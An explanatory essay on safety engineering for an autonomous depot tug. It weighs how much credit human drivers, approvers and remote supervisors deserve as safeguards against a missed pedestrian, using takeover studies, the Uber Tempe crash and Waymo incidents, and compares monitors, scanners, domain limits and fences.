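Two of the largest reductions in the tug's bands so far came from having a driver who keeps watch. The detector is the same, but with that driver aboard, the advisory tug is ASIL B instead of D and its software criticality index is 3 instead of 1. If the driver overlooks the same people as the detector, the driver doesn't protect them, and the developer has skipped safety work that was still needed.

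Designers who count the human as a safeguard argue that people and detectors fail for different reasons. A detector may miss a kneeling man in a grey coat because few of its training images show anyone like him, but a driver who looks at him will see that he is a person. If the detector misses one person in 1,000, and the driver independently overlooks one in ten of those, the two together miss one in 10,000.

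In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 recordings of drivers on real roads taking over from partial automation, which leaves the driver responsible for watching the road, and analysed 6,206 of them. Where the driver braked or steered, that action began before the system disengaged in 65.6% of cases, so most of these drivers weren't waiting for the system to hand over. But the recordings cover only takeovers that happened, so they can't show how often a driver should have stepped in and didn't. Credit for a human in the loop depends on how often that happens.

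Critics doubt that the person is as attentive or independent as the calculation assumes. Kroll and Berzins argue that people who supervise automation are often ineffective because they lose track of what the system is doing, tire of watching it, stop heeding its alarms and get out of practice. Automation also tends to leave fewer people responsible for more of the system's behaviour. Kroll and Berzins think good design can manage these problems, but they deny that human oversight is enough by itself. They base their argument on accidents and earlier research, not new measurements.

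### What a tenfold credit means

Layer of protection analysis, which Chambers applied to a self-driving factory flatbed, assigns the human a probability of failing when needed. For an operator who responds to an alarm, a common figure is one failure in ten, which is credited as a tenfold reduction in risk. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, a page on the Petro Solutions industry site, allows this figure only if the alarm shares no sensors, network links or other hardware with whatever started the trouble and is otherwise independent of it.

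IEC 61511, the functional-safety standard for the process industry, sets four requirements for a protection layer, and a GE software manual lists them. The questions apply each requirement to the tug's remote supervisor.

| Requirement | Question for the tug |
|---|---|
| Independence | Can the supervisor notice a loader whom the detector has missed? |
| Specificity | Does the stop button prevent this particular collision? |
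| Dependability | In what share of cases does the supervisor stop the tug in time? |
| Auditability | Could an outsider check that share from the depot's records? |

The current edition of the standard's third part (IEC, 2016) covers the method in an annex marked "informative", which means it is guidance and doesn't entitle anyone to a tenfold credit. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, some practitioners give an alarm no credit, while others give it more than tenfold, which would rate a person as highly as equipment built to SIL 1. The paper adds that an operator's response should never be the last line of defence. Stack and Delanoy, in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, report from Dow Chemical that safety teams often find it difficult to judge whether the credit is appropriate. They built an assessment method based on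 human reliability analysis to make the decision more consistent.

How much credit the human gets can decide whether a design passes. In Chambers's worksheet, the remote operator and the emergency stop button are each assumed to cut the collision rate tenfold, which brings the estimate to a tenth of the target rate. If the remote operator is also the person who presses the button, this counts one safeguard twice, and with the duplicate credit removed the estimate only just meets the target. Without credit for either, the estimate is one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate.

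Even with a supervisor who deserves the full tenfold credit, the tug's detector could miss only one person in 2.5 million and still meet SIL 2, compared with one in 25 million without the credit. The depot would still need more than 140 years of encounters without a miss to demonstrate the less strict rate.

The allowance also comes from chemical plants, where an operator hears an alarm and often has minutes to act on it. The tug's supervisor has 4 seconds, and no alarm sounds if the tug fails to detect a person.

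### When the machine is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A supervisor who sees no box on the screen and assumes nobody is there makes an error of omission.

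Most of the numbers come from medicine and concern errors of commission. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column converts the results into the credit that each group would deserve as a check on the machine. For example, inexperienced readers still gave a wrong rating in 80.2% of the cases where the machine was wrong, so their credit is 1/0.802, or about 1.2.

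| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Credit as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.2-fold |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3-fold |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 1.8-fold |

None of the groups comes near tenfold. The percentages won't apply to a hospital or a yard, because the suggestions were simulated and users would soon abandon a product that was wrong 30% of the time. The build-up of trust is realistic, though. These readers saw only ten correct suggestions, whereas the tug's supervisor may see correct boxes for months before the first miss.

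*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold. (This must mean the odds, unless unaided accuracy was 10% or lower.) Incorrect support made the professionals less accurate than they were unaided. The same review reports that showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably prevent this and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

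Trials of physicians using large language models have had mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those who could use a model had a median diagnostic score of 76% and those who couldn't had 74%. The difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work that suggests larger benefits when physicians also receive training in AI.

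Those gains show that a person with a machine can do better than the person alone. Crediting the human as a mitigation requires evidence that the pair does better than the machine alone. In the 50-physician trial, physicians using the model scored lower on average than the model alone. Some physicians may still have corrected the model's worst errors while losing points elsewhere, so a hazard analyst would want to count those corrections separately.

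The best evidence against widespread automation bias comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which researchers did little better than chance at identifying which notes physicians had written with a chatbot's help. The physicians apparently weren't copying the chatbot. But the similarity of the notes doesn't show whether the physicians would have caught the chatbot's mistakes, and a physician in a consultation has far more than 4 seconds to think.

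### How long people take to respond

The largest synthesis of takeover times, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), combined 520 average times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time runs from the warning, or from the event itself if there is no warning, until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button.

| Condition | Result |
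|---|---|
| All conditions | 2.72 s on average |
| Immediate risk of collision | 2.25 s on average |
| Driver holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| No takeover request | 0.58 s slower |
| Second takeover compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |

These averages exclude participants who never responded, and most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, which gave them practice. Both make people look quicker to respond. On the other hand, nearly all the studies used simulators, where nobody can get hurt and drivers may feel less urgency. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated a mean of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars.

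Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and warn against designing for the mean takeover time. Takeover times have a long tail, so the slowest drivers may need far longer than average. Liang and colleagues also found that warning drivers earlier than necessary can be counterproductive, partly because they may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

The danger also continues after the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which a car was closing on the vehicle ahead. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation disengaged than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average margin was smallest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The tug has an advantage because a single stop command can apply the brakes at full force. In the advisory tug, where a driver works the pedal, the team should measure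 until the tug has stopped.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US accident investigator, reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

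The investigators found Uber's procedures for assessing risk inadequate, but the design and operating rules show that the company relied on the operator as the primary countermeasure in an emergency. She had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake, notice the danger herself, and take over. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet.

When avoiding a collision would take harder braking than the design allowed, the automation delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

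| Seconds before impact | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Class switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle"; each switch discards her earlier track | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision; one-second delay begins, without an alert | Looking down |
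| About 1 | Delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The vehicle hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. A driver travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) had to brake fully at least 20/(2 × 9) = 1.1 seconds before impact to stop short of her, assuming the 0.92 g (9 m/s²) of braking that the police thought possible on that road. The alert came 0.9 seconds too late for even a driver with instant reactions to do this.

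Both sides of the dispute can cite this report. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. They gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. But they also listed Uber's risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and they described long visual distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

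The operator's qualifications were a poor guide to how closely she would watch the road. She had finished three weeks of training, completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award. Investigators found no sign of impairment or fatigue. Yet she spent 34% of the time the vehicle was moving looking down at the console, once for 26.5 seconds. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, for up to 6.9 seconds at a time.

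About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. With a clear alert, she responded much as people do in the takeover studies. Watching for an error without an alert was a different task, and an analyst who bases credit for it on how people respond to alerts will give too much.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking during autonomous driving. Both companies thought the two radars might interfere, and the brakes couldn't prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three, with no action from a driver. Uber had given up an engineered device and relied on training and procedures, which rank last in the Department of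 Defense's order of preference for mitigations.

Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each test vehicle from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). Any credit for the crew needed to be reassessed at that point, even if the software had stayed the same.

### The supervisor with one tug, then with ten

Video and command delays take up 0.8 of the 4 seconds, which leaves the tug's supervisor 3.2 seconds to notice a person standing still and press the button.

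We can roughly estimate how often that is enough by assuming that response times average 2.25 seconds, as in the urgent takeovers, with a standard deviation of 1.1 seconds, which is typical of the experiments Liang and colleagues list. We also assume a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. For a miss with no alarm, the average rises by 0.58 seconds. These figures assume the supervisor is watching the right screen.

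| Situation | Time left for the supervisor | Too slow, with an alarm | Too slow, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s, person standing | 3.2 s | 16% | 30% |
| 3 m/s, person walking towards the tug | 1.2 s | 87% | 98% |
| 1.5 m/s, person walking towards the tug | 3.45 s | 12% | 24% |
| 1.5 m/s, person standing | 8.7 s | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Tenfold credit requires a failure rate of 10% or less, which only the last row meets. The supervisors may be quicker than the people in the simulators, but they see a small picture of the yard from another room. A depot that wants credit for the other rows should measure its own supervisors' failure rate.

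The supervisor must also be looking. If she looked away as often as the Tempe operator, and failed to see the miss in every encounter where she looked away, she would see 66% of the unannounced misses at full speed and stop in time for 70% of those. That is 46% overall, which supports less than a twofold credit. At half speed she would still have time to respond after a short glance away, but a 6.9-second glance would leave her only 1.8 seconds.

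A better detector could make the supervisor less attentive, because she would have fewer misses to catch. With a single tug, she would have one to catch about once a week if the detector missed one person in 1,000, but only about once every two years if it missed one in 100,000. The depot would still want the better detector, but it shouldn't reuse the credit for her supervision that it measured with the poorer one.

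With ten tugs, the result hardly depends on her reactions. If she watches each screen for two seconds in turn, each tug goes unwatched for 18 seconds at a time. She needs two seconds to notice a person and press the button, so the person must be on the screen she is watching within the first 1.2 of the 3.2 seconds. Her two-second look overlaps those 1.2 seconds in at most (2 + 1.2)/20 = 16% of cases. Halving the speed raises the limit to 44%, which is still less than a twofold credit.

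In the ten-tug arrangement, she would not have to watch ten screens if the tugs alerted her when they needed help. That can work for a blocked route or a dirty lens, when the tug can stop and wait. If a tug fails to detect a person, the alert has to come from a second sensor, and a sensor good enough to trigger the alert could usually cut the drive itself, without the two seconds that a human adds.

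The exception is a sensor with so many false alarms that somebody has to filter them. If each tug makes 29 phantom stops per shift, as assumed earlier, ten tugs would make 290, or one every 100 seconds. Kroll and Berzins describe train dispatchers in Washington who received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds. In 2009 one of those alarms concerned a circuit that could not detect a stopped train. The dispatchers didn't treat it as unusual, and nine people died in the collision that followed.

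### Credit that a team can defend

Critics are right about the default. A team shouldn't lower a band because the design includes a person, and for the ten-tug supervisor it should give no credit at all against a missed pedestrian. But the Tempe findings also suggest that an attentive person could have prevented that death, so refusing credit in every case would ignore a safeguard that sometimes works. Credit for a particular hazard seems defensible when all of these hold:

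- The person can notice the danger without the component that failed. A supervisor who relies on the detector's boxes can't.
- The slowest supervisors on the roster, not the average one, can respond within the margin after all delays.
- The stop command works when the detector, its computer or the main video link has failed.
- The number of vehicles and the other duties in the analysis match those on an ordinary shift.
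- No other safeguard in the calculation depends on the same person.

The first two conditions rule out credit for the supervisor when a person is walking towards a tug that is moving at full speed. A supervisor overseeing only one tug at 1.5 m/s might qualify for credit when a person is standing or kneeling in its path. Even then, the team should enter the credit in the risk estimate for that hazard and keep the detector's band unchanged, unless the scheme has a rule for lowering the band and the evidence meets that rule.

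To test the claim, the depot can stage missed detections during normal shifts. A technician pushes a kneeling dummy into the tug's path and suppresses the detector's report, while the laser scanner stays on to protect anyone nearby. The supervisors know that such tests happen but not when. Late stops count as failures, and so do cases with no response, since leaving those out would repeat the flaw in the takeover averages.

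Using the same bound as for the detector, the depot needs 29 successful stops in a row to show with 95% confidence that supervisors fail no more than one time in ten. If one stop fails, it needs 46 trials in total. If six supervisors each face one staged miss a week, 29 trials take about five weeks. The trials should include the last hour of a night shift, and the depot should check each supervisor's results separately because the combined results can hide one slow supervisor.

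Frequent tests also keep people alert, so the results apply only while the depot keeps testing at the same rate. The depot should repeat the full series when it retrains the detector, changes the video link or gives the supervisor a second tug.

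## Mitigations available in each human role

A supervisor who passes those trials protects people only in one kind of encounter, at half speed, and for as long as the depot keeps testing. The team will therefore want other safeguards, but it has fewer to choose from as the person does less. Most of the safeguards specific to the advisory tug depend on a driver who looks where the tug is going, so they won't work in the unattended yard.

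### Advisory: protecting the driver's own lookout

The driver of the advisory tug can see people whom the detector misses, and the design should preserve this ability. Displaying the detector's uncertainty can help, but confidence scores easily mislead. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2021) describes a way of training a network to report its confidence. The network produces a prediction P and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and training scores the blend cP + (1 − c)T, where T is the correct answer. A low c moves the blend towards the correct answer but incurs a penalty, so the network scores best when it gives a low c only where P is likely to be wrong.

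Boxes that the detector scores at 0.8 might contain a real person 95% of the time or 60% of the time, because the score c isn't a probability. The developers can find out the actual rate only by testing, and they have to test again after each retraining. The score also can't alert the driver to a kneeling loader whom the detector has missed, because there is no box to attach it to. The driver would get more help from shading over the areas where the detector did badly in tests, such as the coupling bay and the gaps between trailers.

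In slow work, people can write down their own opinion before they see the machine's output. The tug's driver has 4 seconds, so the design has to protect the driver's judgement in other ways. The screen should sit outside the driver's view of the path, and the depot's rule should be to brake for people whether or not the sounder goes off.

People can reject a system's advice more easily when they can see the reasons for it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes DAISY, a prototype for hospital emergency departments. DAISY applies rules specified by clinicians to a patient's vital signs and symptoms, then suggests diagnoses and tests, leaving the decision to the clinician. A clinician who doubts a suggestion can examine how the system reached it. Nobody can trace the reasoning of the tug's detector this way by examining its weights, so this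 mitigation is available only for tasks that ordinary code can do.

Drivers need training in the detector's weaknesses, preferably with pictures of people it has missed. The depot has to update the pictures when the developers retrain the detector, or drivers will watch for the old version's mistakes. Training ranks last in the Department of Defense's order of preference for mitigations, so it shouldn't be the only one.

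All of this depends on the driver watching the path for the whole journey. In the approval version, the driver looks when the tug prompts for approval and may be doing something else between prompts.

### Approval: what a "yes" is worth

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a remote agent in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the agent replied "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

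The car had already stopped safely, and the approval step let it move again. A better design would require a second check on a "no", perhaps by another agent or against a different sensor, because that answer releases the car. A "yes" needs less checking because it keeps the car where it is, so a mistaken "yes" only causes a delay.

The person also needs information from a source other than the machine-learning component. A driver who approves the tug's move after looking only at the detector's bounding boxes adds very little protection. It is better for the driver to see the path directly or, if that isn't possible, to watch plain video from a separate yard camera. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, argue that "final approval authority is meaningless" without enough knowledge to be confident in the algorithm.

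An approval can also become outdated as conditions change. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) suggests considering a time of validity for every safety-significant command. A loader who walks out at 1.5 m/s from behind a trailer 3 m to the side of the tug's path reaches that path in 2 seconds, and the tug travels 6 m in that time. If each approval is therefore valid for only 2 seconds, a 60 m journey needs ten of them. If the look before each approval takes 5 seconds, a 20-second drive takes 70 seconds, plus the time lost in stopping and starting.

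If no answer comes, the tug should stay where it is. That default is sensible for one vehicle in an empty aisle, but it can cause trouble across a fleet, as it did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog caused delays that added to the congestion. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that the cars froze and blocked other traffic.

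Some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, somebody may have to free such cars in a particular order. That is difficult when remote assistance treats each car as independent.

The same arithmetic applies in a small yard. Suppose one person approves moves for ten tugs, each tug sends a request every five minutes, and each answer takes 10 seconds. The person has 100 seconds of work in every 300, which is manageable. If the floodlights fail and every tug sends a request every 30 seconds, the person has 100 seconds of work in every 30, and the queue grows until somebody parks some of the tugs. Staffing based on the average hour would therefore be inadequate when the tugs need the most help.

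Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo directed its fleet to pull over, then announced an update to let the cars cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now refining them to suit its scale, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. If the update means fewer requests, the queue will shorten, but people will no longer be involved in some decisions, and the company will need other evidence that the cars make those decisions well.

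### Supervisory: a stop that doesn't need the detector

The supervised tug doesn't pause for permission, so the supervisor has to notice trouble while the tug is moving. Alerts are reliable for faults that the tug can measure in itself. The Department of Defense's guide recommends that an unmanned vehicle alert its operator when its condition degrades, when it rejects a command, and when it unexpectedly loses communication. On the tug, these alerts would cover a failing brake or a lost video link. They won't cover a failure to detect a person unless a second sensor reveals that failure.

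A limit on the number of tugs per supervisor needs enforcement, because staff at a busy depot will be tempted to break it. The supervisor's console could block a second tug from starting while people are in the yard. San Francisco's power cut illustrates why the depot should set the limit for its worst hour.

The stop command should bypass the learned component. On the tug, a separate radio receiver could cut the drive and apply the brakes through its own relay, so that a crashed driving computer can't block the command. The receiver should also brake the tug if it loses the supervisor's signal. If it waits half a second before braking, the tug needs 4.5 m to stop, the same as with a half-second delay in the detector. A shorter wait reduces that distance but makes the tug stop for shorter radio dropouts.

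### Deriving requirements for shared tasks

Interdependence analysis is a way to find out what the supervisor and the tug need from each other. Nagy and Miller adapted it from research on human-robot teamwork for the Navy's weapon safety reviewers. It works in four steps:

1. Break the job into tasks, and each task into the capacities it requires, such as "recognise a person in the coupling bay".
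2. Rate each party's capacity by colour. Green means it can do the task, yellow that it is less than perfectly reliable, orange that it has some capacity but not enough, and red that it has none.
3. Count the ways in which the parties could complete the task. If there is only one way, it is a single point of failure.
4. Ask whether each party can observe, predict and direct the other, and turn each gap into a requirement.

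For the coupling bay, the detector might be orange and the supervisor yellow. The only workable route then runs through the supervisor, and the team should look for another. The last step might produce these requirements for the supervised tug:

| | What the supervisor needs from the tug | What the tug needs from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Plain video and wheel speed, as well as the detector's boxes | A signal that somebody is at the desk with this tug on the screen |
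| Predict | The next 10 m of planned path, drawn on a yard map | A speed limit based on the slowest supervisor's tested response |
| Direct | A stop command on its own radio link | A way to call for attention, and to block a restart until the scanner shows a clear path |

The right-hand column is easy to overlook. A team that lists only what the supervisor needs could build an excellent screen and still let the tug run at full speed when nobody is watching the screen.

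Nagy and Miller tried the method on the Navy's fictional delivery robots. When a robot's vision system identifies the recipient, a person checks the picture on the control screen. The same screen lets the user cancel the delivery, take over the steering, or switch recognition from machine learning to a traditional method. Nagy and Miller concede that checking the picture may not be feasible in other systems, where somebody may have to accept the risk. They also acknowledge that the colour ratings are subjective and that the method doesn't completely solve the problem of evaluating learned components.

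When a mishap is Catastrophic, such as handing a hazardous package to the wrong person, the software criticality index usually stays at 1 even if a human has a chance to intervene. The paper's main conclusion, that human involvement makes a learned function less critical and so removes the need for a code check, therefore needs more caution. Interdependence analysis is better for producing requirements than for justifying a lower criticality band.

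### Unattended: monitors, backup controllers and fences

The Department of Defense's guide calls for redundant safeguards when nobody is watching the system, to protect against failures that a human operator would have prevented. It has 36 precepts for unmanned systems: nine on managing the programme, 12 on operation and 15 on design. The precepts are recommendations, but a programme that departs from one should record why, and the person responsible for accepting the risk should review the decision.

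One of the guide's main ideas is the "deterministic checkpoint", a point where a person or a conventional program reviews what the autonomous software plans to do and can intervene. Engineers can limit the software's authority in time, in space and in how it may move the vehicle. For the tug, a short program with written rules could check every planned move against a yard map and a speed limit. Engineers can verify that program even if they can't verify the detector. The guide also recommends isolating such software, for example by running a ground vehicle's stability checks on a different processor from its navigation.

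Bloomfield and colleagues develop a similar arrangement in more detail. A learned sensor performs the difficult task, guards monitor it, and a recovery function takes over when a guard trips. Neither the guards nor the recovery function uses machine learning, because both need more assurance than the sensor does. Bloomfield and colleagues describe three kinds of guard, shown here with examples for the tug.

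| Guard | What it watches | Example | Would it catch a missed kneeling loader on a clear day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether conditions suit the sensor | A photocell finds the yard too dark | No, because the light is normal |
| Health | Signs of trouble inside the sensor | Small changes to the image change the detector's answer | Only if the answer is unstable |
| Behaviour | Whether inputs and outputs stay within set bounds | Five reported people vanish in a tenth of a second | No, if the detector never reported him |

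One health guard finds the features of an image that most influenced the detector's output, changes them at random, and runs the detector again. If 48 of 50 altered images produce the same output, the confidence is 0.96. At ten images a second, this would require 500 extra runs a second. A wrong output could also receive high confidence, because the detector might output "nobody" for every altered image even when someone is there.

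The last column of the table shows why the tug also needs the laser scanner, which doesn't rely on the detector. All three guards work by detecting signs of trouble with the detector, but a confident mistake in good light may produce no such signs.

Whether a monitor is feasible depends on two conditions. Engineers must be able to describe a region of behaviour that is both safe and useful, in terms simpler than the learned component. The monitor must also detect that the system is leaving that region early enough for the recovery to work. The rule "never approach an object closer than the stopping distance" meets the first condition for a slow tug, but a car in dense traffic would be much harder to operate usefully under the same rule.

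Published trials of runtime monitors are encouraging but small. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot arm for capturing space debris, with 20 written requirements. When researchers injected faults in simulation and on a physical test rig, runtime monitors could detect them. The physical tests also revealed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation. But the researchers chose the faults, so the trials don't show whether monitors would detect a hazard nobody anticipated, such as a loader who is kneeling. The Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group of the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) makes tolerance of inputs unlike the training data a separate objective, but admits that its objectives are still based more on theory than on practice.

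When a guard trips, a simple backup controller has to bring the system to a safe state. The tug's backup controller can brake and hold. A drone can't do that in mid-air, so the mine-inspection drone that Farrell and colleagues describe can retrace its path and land. The Department of Defense's guide describes an unmanned boat that went into its preset "safe" state after its steering cable snapped, then spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. A stopped tug is safe in most of the yard, but the team should consider what happens if it stops across a fire exit.

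Operating-domain limits reduce how often any of this is necessary. They work only if something can detect when the tug is outside its domain, so "daylight or floodlights, below 1.5 m/s in the coupling bay" is a better limit than "good conditions". Another Waymo incident gives an easy way to estimate the value of a speed limit. On 23 January 2026, a student in Santa Monica, California, got out of a car in a queue and crossed quickly between vehicles, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. The remote agent contributed only after the collision, by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb, as the NTSB reports.

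Waymo says that braking had cut the car's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. With equally hard braking from the same point, the car would have stopped in time from √(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph. This estimate relies on the company's rounded speeds, but it suggests that a 15 mph limit beside a school at opening time could have prevented the collision.

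Physical separation is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on detecting the loader, because a fence keeps him off the route even if the detector would have missed him. Technicians still have to go inside the fence, so opening the gate should cut the tug's drive, and the tug should stay off until someone outside resets it.

### When the detector and the monitor fail together

The tug passes 200 people a day, or about 52,000 a year, but most are nowhere near its path. Suppose the tug must brake to avoid someone 4,000 times a year, and the detector misses one person in 1,000. The laser scanner, acting as an independent monitor, misses one in 100.

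| Protection | Calculation | Encounters a year in which nothing stops the tug |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 4,000 × 1/1,000 | 4 |
| With a scanner whose misses are independent | 4 × 1/100 | 0.04, or one in 25 years |
| With a scanner that fails in a tenth of the cases where the detector fails | 4 × 1/10 | 0.4, or one in two and a half years |

The scanner can be equally good overall in the last two rows, missing about 40 of the 4,000 people in both. The tenfold difference depends on whether those 40 include the people whom the detector also misses. The probability that both fail is

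P(detector misses) × P(scanner misses, given that the detector has missed).

The second factor equals the scanner's ordinary miss rate only when the failures are independent.

Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a claim about two cameras that each detect 85% of vehicles. If the cameras fail independently, both miss about 2% of vehicles (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225). If the second camera misses half of the vehicles that the first one misses, both miss 7.5%. Bloomfield and colleagues would want test results showing independence before accepting the 2% figure.

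On the tug, the shared cause might be posture, if the detector was trained on few examples of kneeling people and the scanner's beam passes over them. A more expensive scanner that misses only one standing person in 1,000 would hardly reduce the 0.4, but mounting the existing one lower might remove most of it. Both devices might also fail for reasons unrelated to perception, such as a shared bracket, a shared power supply, or the same person forgetting to clean them. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using a different type of input and a separate computer for the guard, though they describe the different input as only "some defence".

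Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem quickly. To show with 95% confidence that the scanner fails in no more than a tenth of the detector's misses, the scanner must catch 29 of those misses in a row. At four misses a year, that takes about seven years. Showing a failure rate of no more than one in 100 takes 299 consecutive catches, or about 75 years. The team should instead collect every miss it can find in testing, rebuild each scene with dummies, and run the scanner on them.

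### The measures side by side

| Role | Measures specific to the role | What they depend on | What stops working at the next role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Display of weak areas; clear view of the path; training on real misses | A driver who looks at the path throughout | The continuous lookout |
| Approval | Independent view; short-lived approvals; no move without an answer | Time to look, and requests that don't all arrive at once | The pause before each action |
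| Supervisory | Alerts; limit on tugs per person; separate stop circuit | A supervisor who is watching and fast enough | Every measure that needs somebody to notice or respond |
| Unattended | Monitor and backup controller; domain limits; safe state; fence | Safeguards that don't fail in the same cases as the detector | (last role) |

The measures in the bottom row work in all four versions of the tug. A scanner, for example, protects the kneeling loader equally well with or without a driver aboard. A team that expects to remove the driver later should therefore fit the scanner and map the domain limits from the beginning, while a driver is still there to catch any errors.

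### Three strategies and their costs

Engineers who agree that nobody can fully verify the detector disagree about what to do instead. Some would reduce its authority by requiring a person's approval before the system acts, as Nagy and Miller propose. A person's judgement is very different from the detector's, and this approach needs little new hardware. However, it adds wages and delay. With short-lived approvals, the 60 m journey takes more than three times as long. The protection also weakens when requests become frequent, and Waymo's experience suggests that a growing company will want to reduce the number of requests.

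Bloomfield and colleagues propose surrounding the learned component with conventional protection. For the tug, a scanner could cut unprotected encounters from four a year to 0.4 without slowing every journey. But it costs money, needs its own safety evidence, and can't distinguish a loader from a windblown sack. If it stops the tug five times an hour for 20 seconds each, an eight-hour shift loses about 13 minutes, and each sudden stop endangers anyone walking close behind the trailer. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a guard which intervenes too readily can make the wider system unsafe.

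The remaining strategy is to restrict where or when the system operates. Closing the coupling bay to the tug while anybody is working there removes the kneeling loader from its path, which neither a better detector nor a higher-mounted scanner would do. If each closure lasts three minutes and there are 20 couplings in a shift, the depot loses an hour of tug access to the bay per shift. If nearly all of the 0.4 joint failures happen there, the closures bring the number back to about 0.04.

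For this yard, the scanner and the closure are the best combination, because the closure removes the main cause of failure that the scanner and the detector share. An approval step would help less, since the people at greatest risk are those who appear after the driver has given approval. Approval could help more with a machine that makes a few slow, irreversible moves a day, where a careful person has time to check each one.

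Narrowing the domain is technically the simplest strategy, but the operator loses business. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026, the Austin school district had recorded 23 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. The Austin district asked Waymo not to operate while school buses were running, but a district spokesperson said the company had refused (CBS News, *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). Safety engineer Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could also have put safety drivers back in the cars.

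Waymo chose to change the software. It argued that its cars handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week, that none of the Austin incidents had involved a collision, and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. It recalled the software of about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025, but Blad reports that the violations continued. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the federal road-safety regulator was investigating whether the recall had worked. Keeping the cars off the roads during bus hours would have prevented these encounters immediately, though Waymo would have lost fares every school day.
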